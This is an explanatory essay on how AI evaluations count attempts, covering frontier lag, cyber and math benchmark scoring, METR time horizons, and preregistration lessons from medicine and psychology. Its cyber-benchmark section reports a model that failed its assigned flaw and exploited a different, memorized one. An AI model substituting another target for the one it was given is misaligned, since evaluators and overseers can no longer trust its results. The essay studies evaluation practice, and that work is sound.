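Academic studies can understate what AI can do because they often test older or cheaper models. In *Frontier Lag*, a preregistered study, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far behind these models are. They searched a research database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. From the 112,303 records, an AI model selected 18,574 papers that tested named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Gringras and Salahshoor then compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

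The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best available. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 7.9 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 usable papers that stated a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. The typical study seems to test a model behind the best available, but the size of the gap is unclear.

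Readers may not notice, because about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. Of the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether that mode was on. The audit didn't count attempts, but Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers, only 15.1% of which reported how they handled the randomness of the model's answers.

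The audit also illustrates how several limitations might combine. It starts with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and multiplies it by nine factors for handicaps such as less reasoning, a weaker model and missing tools. The result is 9.9%, but nobody measured a system with all nine handicaps. Only three factors come from direct comparisons on this benchmark, and each comparison also involved switching to an older model. The other six are interpolated from other published results.

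Multiplying the factors also assumes they are independent, but extra reasoning, for example, might partly make up for missing tools. Multiplying many factors gives a low result even if each one is mild. Nine factors of 90% leave 39% of the original score.

Gringras and Salahshoor can't tell whether any paper's conclusion would change with a better model. They expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to use models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions did, but they found no significant difference. Their audit therefore doesn't support the suspicion that researchers reach negative conclusions because they use outdated models.

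### How many attempts evaluators make

Evaluators differ in how many attempts they allow and how they combine them.

| Test | Evaluator | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Anthropic | Average of 25 trials | Claude Opus 4.6: 80.8% |
| Simulated company network | UK AI Security Institute | 10 | GPT-5.5: 2 complete attacks |
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | 5 for each flaw, with progress combined | GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
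| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | 1, and best of 4 | GPT-6 Astra: 88.0% and 99.2% |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Repeated, number not given in OpenAI's summary | GPT-6 Astra: 59% on average, 9 of 10 challenges solved at least once |

Averaging 25 trials makes a score more precise, but it still estimates the success rate of a single attempt. ExploitBench comes closer to measuring what a persistent attacker could achieve. It gives a model five attempts at each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and checks for 16 signs of progress toward an attack. If any attempt can run arbitrary code, the model gets full credit for that flaw. Otherwise it gets credit for every sign that appeared in at least one attempt. If one attempt showed signs 1 to 4 and another showed signs 3 to 8, the model would score 8 out of 16, although neither attempt showed more than 6.

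GPT-6 Astra got full credit on every flaw, but OpenAI thinks memorization may have inflated this score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one it had memorized.

The choice of measure also affects how much models seem to have improved. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack tasks from the security company Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of the 10 challenges at least once and GPT-6 Astra solved 9, or one and a half times as many. The average success rate more than doubled, from 27% to 59%. Much of the improvement was therefore in reliability, which matters most to attackers who can't risk many failures. In a separate set of shorter challenges, the average success rate at evading detection barely changed, from 51% for Sol to 52% for Astra, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

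### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 50% and 80% horizons come from a single curve, which predicts the model's success rate from task length. Which one to use depends on how much reliability the reader needs.

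Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. If the curve is logistic (S-shaped) over the logarithm of task length, the success rate on a task of t hours is 1/(1 + t/8). This model has very different horizons for different purposes.

| Requirement | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 99% success in one attempt | 5 minutes |
| 80% success in one attempt | 2 hours |
| 50% success in one attempt | 8 hours |
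| 50% chance of at least one success in five attempts | 54 hours |

Someone who wants to leave the model unsupervised might need the first row, while someone assessing its dangers might need the last. But the 54-hour figure depends on the assumption that tasks of the same length are equally hard for the model, and retrying helps less if they aren't.

The figure would also be an extrapolation, since METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do most of them. Finding the point where a strong model fails half the time requires longer tasks.

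### Discoveries and dangers

A safety assessment has to consider whether a model can succeed at least once, just as a discovery needs only one success. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, begins with achievements that include solving two open problems in black hole physics. It would be inconsistent for a developer to announce the best result of many attempts in mathematics while reporting only a single-attempt success rate for cyberattacks, though developers may be tempted to do so.

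To show such a double standard, we would need a case where a developer gave a model fewer attempts or a smaller budget in a risk assessment than in a search for discoveries. We would also need evidence that more attempts or a larger budget would have changed the risk rating.

By contrast, OpenAI's published attempt counts mostly make its models look riskier. ExploitBench combines five attempts, and on SRE-Bench both the system card and the launch announcement gave GPT-6 Astra's best-of-four score. To test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI let an automated attacker make several attempts and passed the model only if it resisted all of them. In one biology test, OpenAI ran both the normal and the helpful-only version and put the higher score in its table.

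A larger test budget could not have raised GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity risk rating. OpenAI had already given the model its highest rating, "Critical", and the model succeeded in the company's most ambitious published cyber test. The budget for that test still looks suspiciously small next to the one used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. GPT-6 Astra had up to 64 subagents and took 29 hours to break into a test build of a browser, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. That is at most about 2,600 agent-hours. The upper limit for the group of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was 880,000, more than 300 times as high, though that search also used a more capable internal model.

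The number of attempts matters more when a model scores below a threshold. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could debug 41 real problems from the company's own research, as a sign of whether AI could speed up AI development. The model scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 problems and was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for "High" capability. The card's description of the test doesn't give the number of attempts. If the model had one attempt at each problem, it might solve some of the other nine on a retry, and a company using it for research would retry. OpenAI could show whether the model stays below the threshold with retries by publishing its score for several attempts.

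## Using preregistration and what medicine and psychology learned from it

If a company decides how many attempts to count after it has seen the results, readers can't tell whether it chose the number because it fit the question or because it made the results look better. Preregistration removes that choice by having the team publicly record its problems, budget, stopping rule and analysis before it knows the results. Readers can later compare the plan with the report. Medicine and psychology have used preregistration for years, so there is evidence on how well it works and how researchers get around it.

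### What the replication crisis exposed

In the 2010s, psychologists found that many published results didn't reappear when other researchers repeated the experiments. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recounts a large 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes new tests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers in fields including psychology, economics, education and political science. The replications supported 49% of the papers, and the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Some of that fall was inevitable because the project picked only positive claims, and luck tends to inflate the effects behind such claims.

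Several habits had filled the journals with unreliable findings. One was leaving null results unpublished, which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance. Researchers also tried several analyses and reported the one that worked, and many stopped collecting data when the results looked good, without saying so. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reports that about 70% of behavioral scientists in one survey admitted deciding when to stop by looking at interim results.

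### False positives from ordinary choices

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn used simulations to measure how often such choices produce false positives. They generated 15,000 sets of random data with no real effect, starting with 20 people in each group, and counted a finding if any of the permitted analyses gave a p-value below 5%. AI researchers face similar choices, but the false-positive rates from the simulations apply only to the simulated experiments.

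| Choice the researcher leaves open | False positives | Similar choice with AI attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – |
| Which of two outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% | Whether partial solutions count |
| Whether to add 10 people per group after a null result | 7.7% | Whether to retry after a failure |
| Whether to adjust for gender | 11.7% | Whether to exclude refusals or crashes |
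| Which of three groups to compare | 12.6% | Which model or harness to report |
| All four | 60.7% | All four |

They also ran a real experiment, which appeared to show that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 4%. Everything in the short version of the report was true, but it mentioned only 20 students and two songs. The full study included 34 students, a third song and a long list of other questions, including one about Canadian quarterbacks. The team had checked for significance after every ten or so participants. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, and without this adjustment the p-value was 33%.

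The simulations show that ordinary flexibility can produce false findings most of the time. They don't measure how many researchers use all four kinds of flexibility, or what share of failed replications this explains. Simmons and colleagues proposed that authors fix a stopping rule in advance and disclose every measure and condition, but acknowledged that these rules can't reveal experiments that nobody publishes.

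### Antidepressant trials in journals and in the regulator's files

Measuring what is missing from journals requires a list of every study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for new drugs because companies must register every trial they intend to use in an application for approval, specify their methods beforehand and then submit the results, including the raw data. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the journals. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

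| FDA's judgment of the trial | Journal article agreed | Journal article presented it as positive | No article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable (12 trials) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative (24 trials) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those 51 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged only 51% of the 74 to be positive. Missing trials and misleading articles contributed about equally to the gap. If all 51 articles had agreed with the FDA, 73% of them would have been positive, so missing trials raised the share from 51% to 73%, and misleading articles raised it from 73% to 94%.

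The drugs still worked better than a placebo on average. Their advantage was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, so the journals overstated it by about a third. The evidence for selective reporting is unusually strong because both figures describe the same trials. But Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them. The remedy depends on which happened, because requiring companies to write up failed trials doesn't help if no journal will publish them.

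### Heart trials and Registered Reports

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for an effect of registration itself in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on.

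Researchers registered the main outcome before publication in all the later trials and none of the earlier ones. Registration and period therefore coincide exactly, so the data cannot separate their effects. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. For example, the later trials were no less likely to use a placebo (64% against 60%). But ordinary medical care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study does not allow causal conclusions.

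The best hint that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the registered one. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials could have reported success, not far below the 57% of the earlier period. However, this doesn't show whether the earlier researchers chose their outcomes that way.

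Psychology has gone further with Registered Reports. A journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish the study before anyone has results, so neither the author nor the editor gains from a positive finding. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the other papers.

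The format plausibly causes much of this gap, but researchers choose which studies to submit this way. They may prefer it for claims they doubt, and such claims fail more often in any format. Preregistration alone seems to have less effect. Among 193 preregistered psychology studies that were not Registered Reports, the share of positive results was not clearly lower than among 193 similar studies without preregistration, although the preregistered studies typically had larger samples. The promise to publish whatever the result may therefore matter as much as the preregistered plan. A journal or benchmark host could likewise promise to publish the outcome of a registered AI run, even if the system solves nothing.

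### How the reforms fell short

Registration helps only if someone compares the plan with the paper. The antidepressant makers had told the FDA what their main outcomes were, yet 11 articles presented a different result as the main one, and nine of these left out the registered outcome. Readers could hardly have noticed, because the FDA reviews were hard to get. For the eight older drugs, Turner and colleagues needed paper copies that others had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

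Some trial results still went unpublished or were misreported after the United States tightened its rules in the 2000s. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only seven of the 15 that were not positive, up from about one in ten for the older drugs. All five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone, remained unpublished. The improvement is consistent with stricter rules having helped, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and four drugs are a small sample.

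A failure can be hidden even when it is published. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 23 of the original 74 antidepressant trials had appeared only in articles that combined several trials. Only 22% of these 23 trials had a separately reported result for the question they were designed to answer. An AI company that published only the total number of problems solved across many projects would hide its failed projects in the same way.

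Other registrations come too late or are too vague. Many of the older heart trials were added to the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov only after their results were published. A vague plan has almost the same effect as a late one. If the Beatles researchers had registered the prediction that the song makes people younger "after adjusting for background variables", they could still have chosen afterwards to adjust for the father's age.

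Critics also object, correctly, that preregistration does nothing to improve weak theories. If only 1% of the hypotheses that psychologists test are true, most of their positive findings will be false even if every study follows its plan, just as an imperfect checker accepts mostly wrong answers when correct ones are rare. Preregistration keeps the false-positive rate at 5%, but only better theories can raise the share of hypotheses that are true. Similarly, an AI team that registers 100 obscure problems will get an accurate success rate for obscure problems, but that rate is little evidence of how often it would succeed on important ones.

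### Invisible forking

AI assistants have made flexible analysis much easier. In *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, Ashton (2026) calls it "invisible forking" when an analyst and an AI assistant keep changing an analysis and report only the final version. Ashton illustrates this with an insurer that wants to know whether a new approval rule has reduced unnecessary medical scans.

| Analysis requested | Estimated reduction | p-value |
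|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison before and after | 3% | Not significant |
| Adjusted for age and sex | 5% | 8% |
| Emergency scans also excluded | 7% | 3% |
| Only continuously enrolled members | 9% | 1% |

The analyst could defend every step, for example by noting that the rule didn't apply to emergency scans. But the team reports only the last line, and its p-value isn't adjusted for the other three. Ashton argues that AI worsens this old problem because a new analysis takes seconds instead of hours, the assistant doesn't point out how many versions came before, and each change made in a conversation feels like an improvement, although it is also another chance to get a favorable result.

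Vaccaro shows how much such choices can change a conclusion. In a simulation, she tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. She used 2,430 combinations of models, prompts, questions and rules for outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse, so a researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by choosing which combination to report.

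Ashton proposes that analysts commit to one main analysis before using the AI, state which results would make that analysis untrustworthy, and disclose every version they tried. The commitment is not enough by itself, because an analyst who asks the AI whether the data suit the method may simply get reassurance. Ashton's cases are constructed examples, so they show how invisible forking works but don't measure how common it is. When an AI system analyzes data without a person, each version of the analysis resembles an attempt, and the system's makers may report hundreds of versions as one run.

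### A preregistration for AI attempts

A plan for AI attempts has to cover more than a plan for a psychology experiment, because the system being tested is itself easy to change. The table below takes Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents and adapts it for research problems.

| Item | What to register | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Problem list | The exact statement of every problem, and the evidence that it is open | Dropping the problems the system failed |
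| Model | The exact version and settings | Reporting the best of several models |
| Harness | The code, tools and full prompts | Tuning the harness on the registered problems |
| Budget | The limits on money, tokens and time for each attempt | Extending only the promising attempts |
| Stopping rule | The number of attempts at each problem, and which faults allow a restart | Retrying until something works |
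| Checker | The formal statements or grading rules, and whether partial results count | Lowering the standard afterwards |
| Earlier runs | All previous attempts at these problems, with any model | Presenting a known success as a prediction |

A preregistration should define success as carefully as it defines everything else. In OpenAI's October release, the success rate ranged from 3.9% to 9.3% depending on what counted as a success. A company that can choose the definition afterwards is in the same position as the antidepressant makers who changed their main outcome.

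For example, a team might register 50 open problems, with three attempts at each and a limit of $100 and 24 hours per attempt. An attempt that reaches either limit counts as a failure. Only a server fault allows a restart, at most once per problem. A problem counts as solved if Lean accepts a proof of the registered statement. The team promises to publish the outcome for all 50 problems by a set date. The attempts cost at most $15,000, plus any restarts. If the team runs out of money after 30 problems, it should list the other 20 as not attempted, so readers can still see the original pool.

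Some evaluators already work this way, though on ordinary benchmarks and experiments rather than open research problems. *EnvOS* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that operate computers, froze its tasks, budgets, stopping rules and analysis before the first run. Its software blocked any run if the frozen files had changed. An agent that used up its budget counted as having failed, and the evaluators could replace a run only if the model's provider or the test setup had broken down, at most twice per test condition.

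When a registered plan changes, a log of the changes lets readers check whether any of them came after a disappointing result. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) logged 147 amendments to its plan and kept every negative result. That many amendments would make a plan worthless if readers couldn't see them. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a test of a system that writes personalized content, limited in advance how many times its developers could modify the system. It also kept all failed attempts and barred the developers from tuning a later version on the test data and presenting the result as new confirmation.

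Registration can cover conclusions as well as procedures. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to say which results would have changed their conclusion about a model's risk. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered those results beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. If they did, a developer whose model scored near a threshold could not argue afterwards that the threshold was too strict or that retries shouldn't count.

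### Keeping the problem list secret

A company may not want rivals to know which problems it is working on, and an evaluator may worry that developers will train on a published list. Either can publish a cryptographic hash of its list instead. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the file changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same string. When the company or evaluator later publishes the list, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the list hasn't changed.

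The file should also contain a long random string so that outsiders can't identify a predictable list by guessing. If the file named just one of the 652 Erdős problems that were open when Bloom made his selection, a rival who knew the format could hash all 652 possible files in a fraction of a second and see which one matched.

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash appeared, so someone independent has to record when it appeared. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) froze its plan at 09:16:03 UTC on October 26, 2026, but the time was recorded only in the researchers' own private repository. The researchers disclose this, and there is no sign that they backdated anything, but readers have to take their word for the date. Posting the hash on a public registry that adds its own timestamp would have solved the problem for free.

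### Running privately first

Preregistration works in medicine because the patients' results don't exist when the researchers write the plan. With an AI model, a team can get the results first and register afterwards. Suppose a company privately tries each of 1,000 open problems once and solves 20. It then registers only those 20 and runs the same system again. If the system solves 10 of them, the company can report a preregistered success rate of 50%, although its rate on the 1,000 problems was 2%.

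An auditor with access to the company's usage logs could find the earlier runs. Outsiders could also test the same system on problems drawn at random from the same source. If the system solved 50% of the registered problems but 2% of the random ones, that would be strong evidence that the company had chosen its problems with inside knowledge.

A better approach would be for the company to register all 1,000 problems, freeze its system and let a later public lottery draw decide which 50 to test. This would make the trick useless because, on average, only one of the 20 problems the company had already solved would be among them.

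*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes another solution for researchers who use models made by others. These researchers develop their method on current models, register it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released. Nobody outside the model's developer can have tried the method on that model beforehand.

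They tested this with two tasks where a dishonest researcher would want a false result. In one, models had to say which peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when the right answer was none. In the other, models had to say on which of two days people had eaten less, and the researcher would want them to pick the second day more often, although no one had dieted. Across 20 models and 11 ways of asking, when a setup produced the false result with one model, it failed to do so with the next in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second.

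Luck may explain much of the second figure. A setup counted as successful cheating if it chose the second day for at least 53% of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, and the next model, if it also guessed, would miss it 69% of the time. The protocol would still be useful then, because it stops researchers from publishing a lucky result. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment in March 2026 and running it on Grok 4.20, the first eligible release. Six of the seven setups that had produced the false result with the previous model failed. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%.

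### Registering many lists

A company can also make many honest registrations and reveal only the one that turned out best. Suppose it publishes the hashes of 100 lists of ten problems each, and its system has a 5% chance of solving any problem. On average the system will solve one problem for every two lists, but there is a 69% chance that it will solve three or more on at least one list. The company could then reveal only that list, point to the timestamp and claim a preregistered success rate of 30% or more.

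Readers could detect this from the 99 unopened hashes if they were all in one public registry under the company's name. A registry should therefore number each team's registrations, set a date for opening them, and treat every problem on an unopened list as unsolved. If the company opened all 100 lists, readers would see about 50 successes in 1,000 problems, or 5%. A company could still hide lists by registering under several names. Registries can make that harder by requiring a named person to vouch that the team has no other registrations for the same system, so that person would have to make a false statement to hide one.

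### What carries over to AI

In some respects, AI attempts suit preregistration better than clinical trials do. The software can record every prompt, answer and cost automatically, and the team can publish a hash of each transcript as soon as the attempt ends, so later edits can be detected. Tests also cost less to repeat. The heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied each cost more than $500,000 a year, while one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős costs at most about $20,000. A team that finds something unexpected can therefore explore freely and then register a new test to see how often the system can do it, though only the registered test gives an unbiased success rate.

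Vaccaro points out that low costs also make cheating easier. A psychologist has to recruit and pay new participants to try another version of an experiment, whereas another version of an AI experiment may take seconds and cost pennies. Automatic logs don't prevent cheating if the company that owns them decides which ones to show.

The biggest difference from medicine is that nobody can force AI companies to register. A drug company has to show the FDA its failures because it can't sell the drug without approval, while an AI company can announce a proof on its own website whenever it likes. Major medical journals also pressed for registration by refusing to publish unregistered trials, but a mathematics journal with the same rule would have to reject correct theorems. Requiring registration for claims about success rates and costs would make more sense, and benchmark hosts and customers are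 best placed to require it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for summarizing AI evaluations, already includes a question about whether there was a publicly verifiable registration before the evaluation was built.

Models also change much faster than drugs. A plan that names one exact version may be out of date before the run is over, and a provider can alter a model without changing its name. Short runs help, as does a rule for version changes partway through, such as finishing on the old version or restarting and publishing both sets of results. An outside evaluator can register a secret list of problems once and run it on each new model as it comes out. The developer can't do this with its own next model, because it has access to that model for weeks or months before release. For the developer's own claims, someone else has to choose the problems, or they have to be drawn by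 lottery.

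## Writing a disclosure of attempts

Many AI discoveries come from runs that the team didn't preregister, often because it was exploring and didn't know what it would find. Such a team can't prove that it chose its problems or its stopping rule in advance, but it can still publish how many problems it tried, how many times it tried them, what that cost and what people contributed. In September 2026 nine prominent mathematicians recommended that AI companies disclose much of this, and OpenAI's release of 372 results a week later shows how much one company was willing to disclose.

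### The advisory group's recommendations

The nine, who include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, form the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group grew out of an open protest letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than two dozen Fields medalists signed it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI responded by approaching some of the group's future members about an external advisory board. According to AGMAI, these members agreed with OpenAI to create an independent group instead and invited the others to join.

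Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the group's members are unpaid and that, apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing limiting what they say in public. Hairer also admits that nine people are not a representative sample of mathematicians and that companies can ignore them. In a reply to the post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that advising companies was useful, since companies that wanted to meet academic standards could have hired academics long ago.

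AGMAI's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release many results the company had announced without details. The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) reports that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported the recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people with strong views are probably more likely to answer the survey, so the recommendations are well-informed advice but not yet a settled norm.

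Before making any recommendations, the group asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, because other researchers can't use them. This lack of access also matters for counting attempts, since outsiders can't resend a prompt to an internal model to measure its success rate.

For companies that continue anyway, two of the recommendations bear on attempts:

- For each result, publish the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
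- For each solution, document how the company came to use AI on that problem. If it releases many results at once, it should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve.

These recommendations apply only to results that the people who prompted the AI don't understand. If a mathematician fully understands a paper, AGMAI recommends the usual route of a preprint, peer review and talks. A mathematician who tried 50 problems with AI and understood the one proof that worked would therefore not have to mention the other 49.

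The group also doesn't explicitly ask for the number of attempts at each solved problem. A company could send the same prompt 200 times and report the time and cost of the one attempt that succeeded. This would follow the wording of the recommendations, but readers would still overestimate the success rate.

### What OpenAI published a week later

OpenAI wrote that it had drawn on the group's recommendations for its October release. The table compares the two.

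| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Name the model | Called it an "internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts | For ten results |
| Summarize the model's reasoning | For the same ten results |
| State the time and cost | Estimated computing power in hours of ChatGPT Pro, about three for the average result |
| Explain how it chose the problems | Not in the announcement |
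| Count comparable failures | Gave the number of problems tried, about 4,000 |
| Formalize the proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean certificates for 42% of results |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring alternatives |
| Stop testing on proprietary models | Declined |

Leech and colleagues found prompts for the same ten results that have reasoning summaries, but OpenAI's announcement and TechSpot mention only the summaries. Those ten results are less than 3% of the release, and they may not be typical of the other 362 if OpenAI picked them because they were famous or easy to follow.

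The missing prompts may have been easy for OpenAI to supply. OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If those prompts were nearly identical, one template and a list of problem statements would have covered most of the release. A single prompt doesn't imply a single attempt, though, because OpenAI could have sent the same prompt many times.

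The total of 4,000 is the most useful figure in the release, but the problems it counts aren't all comparable. Suppose that 1,000 of them were moderately hard and 3,000 were very hard, and that 360 of the 372 results were on the moderately hard ones. The model would then have solved 36% of the moderately hard problems and 0.4% of the very hard ones, and the overall rate of 9.3% would describe neither group. A breakdown of problems tried and solved, by field and estimated difficulty, would let readers see any such difference.

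OpenAI said it was continuing to test internal models because this would help it develop tools for mathematics and other sciences, and that it was working to release the model behind the results. These are fair reasons for testing, since a developer needs to know what a model can do before releasing it, but they don't justify withholding details of the tests. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the announcement why only ten results have reasoning summaries.

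OpenAI promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases. It also said it would keep updating its standards in response to feedback, but made no specific promise about attempts or failures. Two months later, it seems to have released its disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture without a count of either.

### The Leiden Declaration and DeepMind's scale

Other proposals for reporting AI mathematics mostly concern how people and AI produced a result, not how many attempts failed. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026) has more than 4,400 signatories and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It calls on mathematicians to include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section in their papers, and on collaborations with industry to meet the same standards. It criticizes companies for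 announcing results in press releases and blog posts without the information needed to evaluate them.

The declaration doesn't call for disclosure of failed attempts. An author who interpreted "computational resource" broadly might include the computing power used in failed attempts at the same theorem, but would have no reason to mention attempts at other problems. The declaration describes AI and mathematical practice as of May 2026, before OpenAI ran its model on thousands of problems.

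*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-part scale modeled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. Google DeepMind's team applied both parts to its own results.

| Autonomy | Significance |
|---|---|
| H: primarily human, with minor help from AI | 0: negligible novelty |
| C: people and AI both contributed something essential | 1: new, but not enough for a research paper |
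| A: AI produced the core mathematics | 2: publishable in a research journal |
| | 3: major advance, worthy of a top-five journal |
| | 4: landmark breakthrough |

For example, the team gave an A2 rating to a paper that calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry, because AI produced the mathematics and the result was good enough to publish. The rating would be the same whether the system had succeeded on attempt 1 or attempt 10,000. Feng and colleagues write that this paper grew out of a wider test on research problems, and that the AI made no progress by itself on most of them, but the A2 label doesn't show this.

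The scale is much more informative when combined with a problem pool. DeepMind's sweep of 700 Erdős problems allows this because the team counted its failures. Five solutions had seemed new, but Feng and colleagues now list four because an earlier solution to one problem turned up. They rated three of the four A0 and one A1. The system therefore found something new on 0.6% of the problems, reached level 1 on 0.14%, and produced nothing publishable by itself. The drop from five to four also shows why a disclosure should give the date of its literature search.

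Feng and colleagues also propose "human-AI interaction cards" to make the collaboration transparent. They point out that mathematicians can have an incentive to exaggerate AI's role in their own work, because it attracts publicity. An account of the human contribution can therefore understate it as well as overstate it.

Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, suggest describing AI's role separately in formulating the problem, solving it, checking the solution and explaining it. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) gives such an account. It credits Claude with the ideas, the proofs and the verification code. The human author chose which problems to attack and when to abandon them, ran the computations and caught many of the model's errors. The decision to abandon a problem is part of the stopping rule, so such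 an account should also give the number of problems abandoned.

The reporting checklist in *From Solvers to Research* comes closer to what readers need to calculate a success rate. It covers the problems attempted, the approaches that failed and the denominator.

### Objections to disclosing failures

The most technical objection is that attempts are hard to define when many agents work together. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search, for example, agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. Even detailed records don't solve this problem. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a project on Banach spaces (a topic in mathematical analysis), publishes records of searches and failed approaches but warns readers not to treat them as separate results. Its 211 records of partial results come from only 185 papers.

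A team can state what it counted as an attempt and also report the number of problems tried and the total spending, neither of which depends on that definition. Readers who disagree about whether 60 subagents made one attempt or 60 will still calculate the same cost per solved problem.

Companies may also consider their prompts and costs commercially sensitive, which is reasonable for a harness that took months to build. But *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) argues that secrecy could turn prompting into a "secret art", and compares this to sixteenth-century mathematicians hiding their solution to the cubic equation. It praises the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory, because the entire two-page prompt is public, although the exact version of the model remained secret. The prompt told several agents to pursue different approaches and others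 to look for errors, which is useful to know for anyone working on a similar problem.

Publishing the number of failures reveals far less about how a system works than publishing a prompt does. A company can also state costs at public prices, as OpenAI did in August, without revealing its own costs. If it fears that rivals will learn which problems it is working on, it can publish totals and show the list of problems to an auditor.

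Keeping the number secret doesn't stop people from guessing it. After the ten results of August, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) shared a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2%. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, and OpenAI could correct it only by publishing the real number.

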